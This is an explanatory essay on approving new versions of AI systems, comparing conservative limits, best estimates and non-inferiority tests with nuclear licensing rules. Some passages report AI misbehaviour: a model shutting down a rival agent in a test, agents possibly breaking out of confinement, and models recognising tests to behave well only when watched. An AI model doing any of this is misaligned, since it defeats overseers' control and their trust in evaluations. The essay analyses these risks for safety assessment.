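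*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds these to give the output z. The simplest method passes ranges from layer to layer. It bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and therefore z between −4 and 4. The true range of z is only −2 to 2, because z equals 2x₁. The method gives a wider range because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated.

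Suppose the safe limit for z is 3.5. The first calculation cannot prove that z stays within it, so the verifier splits each input's range at zero and repeats the calculation for the four smaller regions. The highest possible value is now 3, which proves the property. Better methods track how y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, and get the exact answer here without splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines both ideas and can process tens of thousands of regions at once, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains.

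But splitting can take a very long time. For a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time taken by a method that always reaches an answer grows exponentially with the network's size. An annual competition gives an idea of the network sizes that researchers attempt. The figures below come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

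| Network in the 2026 competition | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the test problems, and the tools may not solve every one. The largest network also comes with some easy questions, such as whether changing a single pixel can alter the answer. It entered the competition in 2022, and nothing in the 2026 set is larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the developers of α,β-CROWN use one of its additional methods, mixed integer programming, only for smaller networks.

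One obstacle is computer memory, because standard tools need all the weights and intermediate results on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the data between two processors. One method halved the peak memory but made the proven limits far too loose for deeper networks. Another used 34–39% less memory on wide networks without changing the limits, and they used it to complete a proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 networks. A language model with 7 billion weights is still about 50 times the size of VGG16.

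The tools also prove narrower claims than "the network is safe". For the vision transformers, they check whether the answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most one shade in 256. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof may show only that a wrong answer is stable. Proofs for controllers can be more useful. In one set of competition problems, the tools check whether a learned controller keeps a small simulated aircraft stable, but that network has only 275 weights.

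The verifier may contain errors too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and gives 10 for a right one. An AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding can therefore change the result for a case very close to the limit.

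Such a proof covers only one set of weights, which is a drawback when approving changes because the developer has to run the verifier again after every retraining. This may be quick, since many of the competition's image problems allow 100 seconds each, and the verifier may return a specific input that breaks the property. But a new version can fail even though the old one passed, whereas the tank's limit holds for both versions.

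### Outputs with no safe range

No simple range separates safe text from dangerous text. If a chatbot advises a patient to take 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg, the reply differs from the correct one by a single character. A program can easily limit the length of a reply, but that does not limit the harm. Open-ended computer use is even harder to bound, because an agent can combine permitted steps into a harmful sequence. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions open to a fully autonomous system, let alone decide which are safe. If so, a monitor could react only after the system had reached an unsafe state.

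A defender of conservative limits can reply that the developer should limit the system's effects instead of its words. A drug pump can block any dose above a fixed maximum, whoever or whatever requests it. An agent can work on an isolated network with no access to money or to other people's machines.

This reply works better for the pump than for the agent. The pump's maximum stays the same however clever the model is, but an isolated network confines the agent only if it can withstand the agent's attacks. Confinement therefore depends partly on an argument that the agent is unable to break out (an inability argument), which can fail for a more capable version. A faulty setting can also defeat confinement, as OpenAI found in September 2026, just as a second open inlet would invalidate the analysis of the tank.

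Another possibility is to check each output before anyone uses it. Adelard's examples are modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system. If conventional tools can reliably reject bad designs, the AI may be worth using even if most of its designs fail. A new version then needs no safety proof of its own, because the check applies to whatever it proposes. But there must be enough time to carry out the check. The nuclear regulators distinguish uses where people can verify an output within a reasonable time before acting on it from uses where they cannot.

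If neither approach works, the strict version of the view implies that nobody should approve the system for uses where failure would be intolerable. The regulators come close to this when they write that some failures would have consequences so severe that justifying the use of AI would be very challenging. If applied to everyday AI products, the strict version would rule out many that people already use.

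### Monitors that miss the danger

The tank's monitor has an easy job, because it only has to read a water level. Many others have to judge something more complicated, and Adelard finds weaknesses in each of the main kinds:

- Environment monitors check whether the inputs are of the kind the model can handle. An image classifier may need certain lighting, for example, but deciding whether a given photograph meets that condition can be beyond current technology.
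- Health monitors look at the model's internal state, often by asking for a confidence value. This value usually comes from the model itself or depends on its outputs, and Adelard warns against treating it as a probability.
- Behaviour monitors check the outputs, but they are unlikely to recognise every wrong one.

Retraining can invalidate some of these monitors but not others. A water-level sensor works the same way for any controller, but if a detector of unfamiliar inputs relies on the training data or the model's internal values, retraining can make its old settings wrong. The developer then has to revalidate the monitor along with the model, which removes much of the advantage of a separate safety argument.

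The best reply is that a monitor does not have to determine whether the model is right. The tank's monitor prevents overflow without calculating the best flow. Engineers can look for a similarly simple quantity to monitor in other systems, such as a vehicle's location or a robot's reach. Adelard's examples include geofencing, which uses location tracking to keep a vehicle within a permitted area.

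Even a correct warning is of little use without a safe way to respond. Closing a valve makes the tank safe, but switching off a moving car's controller may not make the car safe. Adelard expects many AI systems to hand over to a person, because a conventional program usually cannot do the same job. The nuclear regulators add that people who see a system work well every day may stop watching it. A better version could therefore make the human backup worse by giving the operator fewer reasons to pay attention.

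### Limits that turn out to be wrong

A limit meant to be conservative may be inadequate if it rests on incomplete knowledge. Since 1997 the NRC has studied how fuel cladding behaves in accidents, including the effects of different alloys and longer use in the reactor. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), explains that this research found previously unknown ways for cladding to become brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal operation, which speeds up the damage in an accident. As a result, cladding that meets both the 2,200°F and 17% limits may still become brittle.

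A large margin below 2,200°F helps, but the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K do not guarantee one, and overestimating decay heat does not make up for a lack of knowledge about hydrogen. A developer who sets limits around a learned model faces the same problem. If a safe range is based on experience with one machine or one group of patients, the developer has to ask whether it still applies when the new version is used with a different one.

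The limit had the merit of being a definite number, which researchers could test. But correcting it has been slow. NRC staff sent the agency's commissioners a draft final rule on the matter in 2016, and the commissioners returned it in 2024. The 2026 proposal would deal with the brittleness findings through a voluntary alternative to the current rule. The NRC would continue its yearly safety assessments for plants that keep the old limits.

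The same proposal would relax another part of the analysis, which the agency considers too strict, by no longer requiring plants to be designed for the largest and least likely pipe breaks. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the wider package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". However, the agency's own research suggests that the existing rules may be too lenient about cladding.

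### What tight limits cost

Limits can also take away the reason for using AI. In the tank example, the monitor could safely wait until the reading reached 9,300 litres. If the valve took 60 seconds to close and the sensor might read 1,000 litres too low, the monitor would have to act at 5,900 litres, and the plant could not use about 40% of its tank. Adelard describes the same trade-off for environment monitors. A developer could restrict a model to tested inputs, but a main benefit of AI is that it can deal with new ones.

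Better equipment can recover some of the loss. A faster valve or a more accurate sensor would let the plant use more of the tank without reducing safety. Appendix K has worked in a similar way since the NRC relaxed it in 2000. An owner who can show that the plant's power measurements are accurate enough may assume less than 1.02 times the licensed power, though never less than the licensed power.

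Better equipment does not help when the worst case is intolerable but the system would do more good than harm, as with the tumour classifier. Having a radiologist also read every scan would limit the damage from missed tumours but give up much of the time saved. The nuclear regulators accept that a safety benefit may outweigh the risk of failure. In their example, AI takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material. The risk that it damages the chamber may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. But to compare the two, an approver needs a realistic estimate of how often the AI will fail, which a conservative limit does not provide.

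## The view that a best estimate with stated uncertainty is enough

Supporters of best-estimate analysis would base approval on a realistic prediction, which a conservative limit does not provide, and a statement of how far that prediction could be from the truth. The approver applies caution only once, when deciding how much confidence to demand.

### What stacked pessimism hides

A conservative analyst adds an allowance to each assumption separately, and the combined effect is hard to tell. Suppose a calculation has five independent inputs, and the analyst sets each to a value so bad that only 5% of real cases are worse. The chance of all five being worse is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. With eight inputs it would be about one in 26 billion. Two analysts could follow the same rule and, without intending to, end up with very different degrees of caution.

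Assumptions that are pessimistic about one hazard may also be optimistic about another. To prove that the tank of contaminated water could not overflow, the engineer assumed that the inlet was fully open and that nothing left the tank. The tank can never run dry under those assumptions. If running dry would wreck a pump downstream, a retrained controller that keeps the level lower would make that damage more likely, but the overflow calculation would not show the added risk.

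Pessimism can also block improvements. Suppose another retrained version of the tumour classifier finds 94 of 100 test tumours, and the old version found 1,800 of 2,000. The 95% lower confidence bounds are about 88.5% for the new version and 88.8% for the old one, so an approver who compares pessimistic values keeps the old version. But by the best estimates, the new version would find 40 more tumours in every 1,000. A classifier no better than the old one would find 94 or more of 100 only about 12% of the time. The new version is rejected because its test was small, and a new version will usually have less evidence behind it than the one already in use.

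### Realistic analysis in American nuclear rules

The NRC faced the same objection to the pessimistic rules of Appendix K. By the 1980s, experiments had shown that calculations made under those rules usually overstated how hot the fuel cladding would get. The 1988 amendment allows a plant owner to use a realistic computer model instead, but the owner must compare it with experiments and assess the uncertainties in the model and its inputs. The owner must then show "a high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. In 1989 guidance, the NRC's staff accepted 95% as high enough.

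The limits themselves did not change. Suppose the Appendix K calculation for a plant gives 2,150°F, just below the limit of 2,200°F, while a realistic analysis gives 1,900°F even after allowing for uncertainty. The owner wants to use a new fuel that would add 100°F to either result. Under Appendix K the plant would fail at 2,250°F, but under the realistic method it would pass at 2,000°F, with 200°F to spare. The cladding would behave the same way whichever method was used, so the owner gains this room only from better knowledge.

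### Where the number 59 comes from

A realistic calculation may depend on dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break, the power of the reactor and the speed at which heat leaves the fuel. Trying just three values for each of 20 inputs, in every combination, would take about 3.5 billion runs of a slow computer program. Nuclear engineers avoid this with a method that rests on a result the American statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941:

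1. The analyst describes the plausible values of each input and how likely each value is.
2. The computer draws one value for every input at random and simulates the accident, which gives one peak temperature.
3. The analyst repeats this until there are 59 temperatures and keeps the highest.

To see why 59 is enough, let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. A single random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below T. The chance that all 59 do so is:

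0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The chance that at least one of the 59 runs reaches T is just over 95%, and if any run does, the highest does too. If the highest temperature is below 2,200°F, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below that limit. With 58 runs, the chance that none reaches T is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

The calculation does not depend on the number of inputs, so 59 runs are enough for three uncertain inputs or 300. The analyst also does not have to assume anything about how the resulting temperatures are distributed. But the rule limits cladding oxidation and hydrogen as well as temperature, and making the same claim about all three together takes 124 runs.

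The method does not limit the remaining 5% of outcomes, which could be slightly or disastrously hotter. An approver can ask for 299 runs to cover 99% of outcomes, but some outcomes will always remain outside the claim.

The owner also has to fix the number of runs beforehand and accept the result. Suppose slightly more than 5% of possible outcomes exceed the limit, so the plant should fail. A set of 59 runs will miss the problem nearly 5% of the time. An owner who may discard a bad set and try again, up to three sets, will get a passing result nearly 14% of the time. A developer who reruns a safety test until the model passes raises the chance of a false pass in the same way.

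### What the 59 runs take for granted

The mathematics accounts only for error from random sampling. It relies on a validated simulator, meaning one that engineers have compared with enough relevant experiments to know how wrong it tends to be. If the simulator gives every temperature 200°F too low, the highest of 59 results is also 200°F too low, and 59,000 runs would not reveal the error. Where engineers know that the simulator and the experiments disagree, they can treat the disagreement as another uncertain input and sample from it, but they cannot do this for a physical effect that nobody has noticed.

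The analyst must also know how the inputs vary in reality. Suppose a valve closes in 8 to 10 seconds when new but takes up to 15 after years of use. If the analyst draws only from the factory's figures, none of the 59 runs will include the slower closing times of worn valves.

A conservative analysis can go wrong for similar reasons, as the NRC found with its limits on brittle cladding. But it often has some margin that may cover an unnoticed error. A best estimate gives up this margin to be more realistic, which is sensible only if somebody has checked the simulator.

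### Approving plant changes on computed risk

In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving realistic calculations a larger role in its rule on changes that a nuclear plant may make without its prior approval, 10 CFR 50.59. Plant owners could use computed risk to show that a change is small enough. They would take the risk from a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways an accident could develop and multiply the frequency of each starting fault by the chances of the later failures.

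The thresholds appear in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter of 24 July from the NRC's expert advisers. Core damage frequency is how often serious damage to the reactor core is expected, and large early release frequency is how often a large escape of radioactivity is expected early in an accident.

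| Measure | Largest increase from one change | Cap on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, per reactor-year | Less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ (one in 2 million) | Less than 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) |
| Large early release, per reactor-year | Less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 20 million) | Less than 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |

The caps matter because small increases add up. A plant that starts with a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 160 changes, each just under the threshold, before reaching 10⁻⁴, five times its starting frequency.

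A change must also leave adequate safety margins and several layers of protection (defence in depth), so that one failure does not lead straight to an accident. An owner therefore could not approve a change on the computed risk alone.

An invented example shows why that matters for AI. A fault occurs once in 100 years, and the core overheats only if both emergency pumps then fail to start. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, so the accident frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ a year. The owner gives both pumps a learned controller, and tests suggest each pump will now fail in 1.2% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the frequency rises by 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the change passes.

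However, both pumps now run the same learned model, and a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too. If they always fail together, the accident frequency is 0.01 × 0.012 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The increase is then more than 200 times the threshold, and this one accident exceeds the cap for the whole plant. Both calculations use the same measured failure rate of 1.2%. Risk analysts allow for shared failures, usually using records from similar equipment, but a newly trained controller has no such record.

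The proposal would also change how owners revise the computer models behind their safety calculations. These models simulate the plant, for example to predict cladding temperature, and need not involve machine learning. At present the NRC has to review many revisions to them. Under a new section, 50.221, an owner could make these revisions without review if it had an acceptable programme for checking its models. The programme would have to cover verification (whether a model solves its equations correctly), validation (whether its results match reality) and the size of the remaining uncertainty. According to the committee, the exemption would apply to models of low or medium risk.

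Draft guidance issued with the rule combines conservative and realistic analysis according to how often an accident's starting event is likely to occur:

| Frequency of the starting event | Analysis required |
|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 reactor-years | Traditional conservative analysis |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million | Realistic analysis, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
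| Less than once in a million | Usually none |

To place an event in the first two groups, the analyst uses the upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency instead of the most likely value. An event therefore qualifies for realistic treatment only if good evidence shows that it is rare. The realistic analysis must also deal with "cliff-edge effects", where slightly worse conditions make the outcome much worse.

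Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments, so the rule was then still a proposal and its final thresholds may differ.

### The committee's reservations

The committee supports the proposal "at a high level" and agrees that some older requirements are too conservative. It considers using computed risk consistent with decades of practice. It acknowledges concerns about the quality of the risk assessments and the treatment of their uncertainty, but thinks repeated peer reviews at existing plants have shown that owners can address these concerns.

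The committee's main doubt about self-approved changes concerns safety margins and defence in depth, which the numbers leave out. The draft guidance is detailed about acceptable frequencies, but for margins and defence in depth it requires little more than "documentation and justification" from the owner. Deciding whether a change has weakened them takes considerable qualitative judgement. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review a request, but under the proposal the owner would make it without a prior check. The committee recommends that the NRC focus its early audits on these judgements and adjust the guidance if necessary.

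The committee also expects section 50.221 to suit established suppliers, which have long operating experience and plenty of test data. Developers of advanced reactors have neither and may find the section hard to use. The committee similarly questions the draft guidance's assumption that complying with the existing rules inherently provides enough defence in depth. Those rules grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors, and a design with a different coolant may fail in other ways.

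The committee warns that the rule may contain contradictions because it is broad and was drafted quickly. It also warns that removing fixed requirements could create new vulnerabilities.

These reservations apply to learned models because a new version is more like the advanced reactor than the established one. It may perform very well, but the records and experiments needed to support its error bars do not yet exist.

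### What could play the simulator's part

A reactor program draws on physical laws and on experiments with real pipes and steam. Developers of learned models have no equivalent for predicting how a model will behave, but they have partial substitutes.

Developers can predict a language model's loss well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and it usually falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power in training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such a prediction rests on something like a validated simulator. But an approver wants to know whether the new version can break into a bank's computers or will mislead its users, and the loss does not settle either question.

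A smooth improvement can produce a sudden change in what the model can do. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 99% in 82%. A developer who measures only completed attacks might see almost nothing for several versions and then a dangerous jump. Measuring the separate steps would give more warning, as long as the developer has guessed which steps the attack needs.

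Another substitute is to extend a trend in test scores, but the trend may change. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, the models made 12 months of progress on the old trend in a little over six months, or in about four or eight months at the ends of the interval, so safeguards scheduled by the old trend for the end of those 12 months would have been months late.

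METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's contribution to research. The old trend could not have shown this, just as a reactor simulation cannot show an effect that nobody programmed into it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about a speed-up that METR already knew to look for. A forecaster in October 2025 would have based error bars on earlier scores, from a time when AI contributed less to research.

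Outsiders also have trouble checking such estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

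The fullest substitute for a simulator is a risk report, in which a developer combines test results, experience and judgement into an overall estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". In one controlled test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

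Anthropic builds its argument from eight main claims, most of which are estimates given in words rather than numbers. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. If they did, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Such wording leaves a lot of uncertainty, because ordinary English allows quite different readings of it. If "very unlikely" means 2% and the safeguards work 60% of the time, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.8%. If it means 10% and the safeguards work 50% of the time, the chance is 5%, about six times as high.

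To support the first of these two claims, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, details of how it trained the covered models, and an assessment of their conduct. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, making earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

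METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

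Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

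### Why "probably low" is not a bound

A reviewer can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject the case for it. As with model B's escape test, a reassuring result adds little if it would also be likely when the danger is real. Suppose such a result is 95% likely if the risk is low and 60% likely if it is high. A reviewer who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low would now be about 86% sure. Low risk is still the best guess, but there is about a 14% chance that the risk is high.

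Running more tests of the same kind would not provide a bound either. A developer could imitate the 59 runs by giving a model 59 tasks drawn at random from its real work. If the model misbehaved in none of them, the developer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 5% of such tasks. An agent that does 40 tasks a day might still misbehave almost twice a day.

Even that modest claim fails if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If a model recognises every test, all the results share the same error, like those from a reactor simulator that always gives temperatures that are too low. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but acknowledges that its measures of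 test recognition are imperfect.

METR's best guess is also based mainly on what the model cannot do, so it may not hold for an upgraded model. When the review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic had already finished training at least one newer internal model, according to METR's dates for the training runs.

An approver should sometimes act on the average risk rather than the most likely value. Suppose an approver is 90% confident that a change carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, but sees a 10% chance that a different view of the model is correct and the risk is 3%. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%, nearly four times the most likely figure. About three-quarters of it comes from the view that the approver thinks is probably wrong. Even an approver who rejects deliberate pessimism should use the average here, and so needs to know how high the risk would be under the less likely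 view.

### What a defender can still claim

A defender of best estimates can accept all this and say that METR did what the view requires. It gave its best guess and the reason for it, then stated how weak the supporting evidence was. That tells an approver more than the bare fact that nobody has proved the model safe. The review also suggests what to work on, such as better monitoring and tests that would detect a higher risk. An estimate can also change with new evidence, as Anthropic's did when it went from "very low" to "low", while a fixed limit stays the same until someone rewrites it.

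This defence works if the approver takes the stated uncertainty as seriously as the estimate. "Probably fine, but we are not sure" may be a good reason to approve a customer-service model, whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but it is a poor reason to give a new model control of something that could kill many people.

How an approver uses the estimate matters most near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. If a developer acts only when its best estimate reaches a threshold, and its errors are as often too low as too high, it will fail to act on about half the models exactly at the threshold. Acting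 when crossing becomes plausible would prevent many of these misses but cause some false alarms.

Better evidence would make the error bars more trustworthy, but people have not yet agreed on what that evidence should look like. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

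A partial remedy would be for developers to publish numerical predictions before each update and compare them with the results. Suppose a developer gives 20 ranges for separate measurements, such as the rate of false alarms or broken code, and is 90% confident in each. About 18 of the ranges should contain the measured value. If only 12 do, the developer's ranges are too narrow, because 20 independent ranges that each had a 90% chance of being right would yield 12 or fewer correct less than once in 2,000 times. After several updates, an approver would know how far to trust the developer's ranges for common failures. The record could not test predictions of catastrophe in the same way, because even a developer that badly underestimated the risk might go through many updates without one.

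## The view that the new version need only be no worse than the approved one

Some approvers would allow a change if the new version is no worse than the approved one, or worse by no more than a small, stated amount. They would not need to know how safe either version is in absolute terms, only how the two compare. A developer may be able to make this comparison even when it cannot say how dangerous a model is.

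### What a comparison can settle

The argument starts from the risk people already run with the old version, which somebody approved and which is still in use. Keeping that version has consequences too, so refusing a new one that is no riskier does not make anyone safer.

Differences are also easier to measure than absolute levels, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. Suppose the tumours in a hospital's test set are easier to spot than those in its patients, so that both versions of a classifier score six points too high. The difference between their scores is still correct. Similarly, a reactor simulator that underestimates every temperature by 200°F may still correctly show that a new fuel raises the temperature by 100°F.

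Running both versions on the same cases also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the old classifier finds 360 of 400 tumours and the new one finds 362, including ten that the old one missed, but misses eight that the old one found. The comparison depends only on those 18 tumours, because both versions treat the other 382 alike. At 95% confidence, the new version's detection rate is no more than about 1.2 percentage points lower, which is within the 2 points that the hospital's regulator allows. If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 400 tumours and got the same scores, it could not have ruled out a loss of almost 3 points.

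OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of such a comparison, and did not have to estimate how likely either model was to cause a disaster.

Comparing the two versions cancels out testing errors only if those errors affect both equally. If the new model is better at recognising tests and behaves well during them, the comparison will make it look safer than it is. People also accepted the old version at a certain scale of use, so their acceptance may not extend to a new version that is used more. A program that makes one harmful error in 10,000 uses makes ten a year if people use it 100,000 times a year. If a cheaper version with the same error rate is used 10 million times a year, it makes 1,000.

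The standard also has to allow the new version to be slightly worse. If a developer had to show at 95% confidence that the new version was not worse at all, a version exactly as good as the old one would pass only 5% of the time, however large the test. This is why statisticians use a non-inferiority margin, which sets how much worse the new version may be. American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with small increases in risk.

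### The American rule on plant changes

Since the 1960s, a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 has let nuclear plant owners make some changes without asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, reports in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) that under the old version of the rule, owners prepared licence amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant, and withdrew some beneficial changes to avoid the process. According to the NRC, its commissioners told staff in March 1998 to let changes with only "minimal increases" in probability or consequences go ahead without prior approval. The revised rule followed in October 1999.

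The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers analysed. The owner must first show by ordinary engineering that the change is safe. The rule then determines whether the NRC must review it too. NEI calls this a threshold for review, "not the final determination of safety". The owner needs a licence amendment if the change affects the technical specifications (operating requirements written into the licence) or meets any of eight criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria from eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

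| The owner must ask first if the change would | Yardstick |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | Approved analysis |
| 2. Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Approved analysis |
| 3. Make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse | Approved analysis |
| 4. Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse | Approved analysis |
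| 5. Make possible a different type of accident from those analysed | Accidents already analysed |
| 6. Make possible a malfunction with a different result from those analysed | Malfunctions already analysed |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release | Fixed limit |
| 8. Depart from the method used in the safety analysis | Approved method |

Criteria 1 to 4 resemble non-inferiority tests. NEI explains that "consequences" here means radiation dose. The rule sets no numerical limit for a "minimal" increase, although the NRC's 2026 proposal would let owners use computed risk to show that an increase is small enough.

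Criterion 7 protects the three barriers that hold in radioactive material: the fuel cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. The test is whether a change would exceed a barrier's design limit, regardless of the size of the increase. If the containment's design limit is 50 pounds per square inch, a change that raises the calculated pressure from 45 to 49 meets the limit, but one that raises it from 49.5 to 50.5 does not. Altering the limit also requires approval, so the owner cannot avoid a review by raising it.

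Criteria 5 and 6 catch changes that a comparison of accident rates would miss. Suppose a coding agent gains permission to make bank transfers. It may write better code, but it can now fail in a way that nobody analysed. If AI developers had to follow a similar rule, many large upgrades would probably need outside approval for this reason alone.

The owner applies the criteria itself, keeps a written evaluation, and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. In guidance issued in June, the NRC (2026) also accepted an alternative to the criteria, a risk-informed method of evaluating changes set out in the industry document NEI 22-05.

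### When a better result needs approval

Criterion 8 covers changes to the calculation, even if the owner does not change the plant. An owner may alter part of an approved method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". The owner may also switch to a different method that the NRC has approved for the intended use.

NEI calls a revised method's result "conservative" if it is closer to the limit than the approved method's result. In its example, the approved method gives a peak containment pressure of 45 pounds per square inch during an accident, and the limit is 50. The owner doesn't need approval to adopt a revised method that gives 48, but does need it for one that gives 40, even though 40 looks safer.

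The reason is that a lower result could let the owner make later changes without permission. Suppose the owner wants to replace some equipment, which would add 7 pounds to the peak. It would need permission under the approved method, which would put the new peak at 52, but not under the method that gives 40, which would put it at 47. If that method is accurate, the old one overstated the peak. But if it is wrong, the owner would be relying on margin that doesn't exist, and no regulator would have checked the calculation. A method that gives 48 leaves less room for later changes than the approved one, so there is less need to check it first.

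Results are "essentially the same" if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis. In an example from correspondence that the NRC published, an analyst runs the same method on a mainframe and a workstation, and the results differ by less than 1%. That is within the margin of error, so the owner doesn't need approval.

NEI also separates a method from the facts the analyst puts into it. If the owner installs a pump with a different flow rate, the new rate is an input, and the owner judges the change under the other seven criteria. But if the NRC accepted a method because one of its inputs was pessimistic, that input counts as part of the method. One of NEI's examples is using 120% of the decay heat in a 1971 model, the same allowance that Appendix K requires. An owner could not treat a change from 120% to 105% as only a change of input.

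Emergency cooling calculations fall under a more specific rule, 10 CFR 50.46. Its 50°F reporting threshold also applies to the change from an earlier result rather than the distance from the limit. If a corrected calculation lowers the peak cladding temperature from 1,900°F to 1,840°F, the owner must report it promptly, although both figures are far below the 2,200°F limit.

The rule on methods can delay the use of a more accurate calculation. This is one reason the NRC proposed relaxing the rule in 2026, according to Power Magazine.

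### Changing the test together with the model

AI developers often revise their tests when they revise their models. They may write new tasks, use stronger prompts or have a different language model mark the answers. Comparing the old version's score on the old test with the new version's score on the new test can then be badly misleading.

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It allows harmful answers to at most 10% of the prompts, and the approved version gave them to 6%. The developer then trains a new version and also changes the test, and the new version scores 4% on the changed test. The new version no longer looks like an improvement when the developer runs both versions on both tests.

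| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 6% | 3% |
| New version | 8% | 4% |

On either test, the new version gives a third more harmful answers than the approved one. It appeared to be an improvement only because it was given an easier test.

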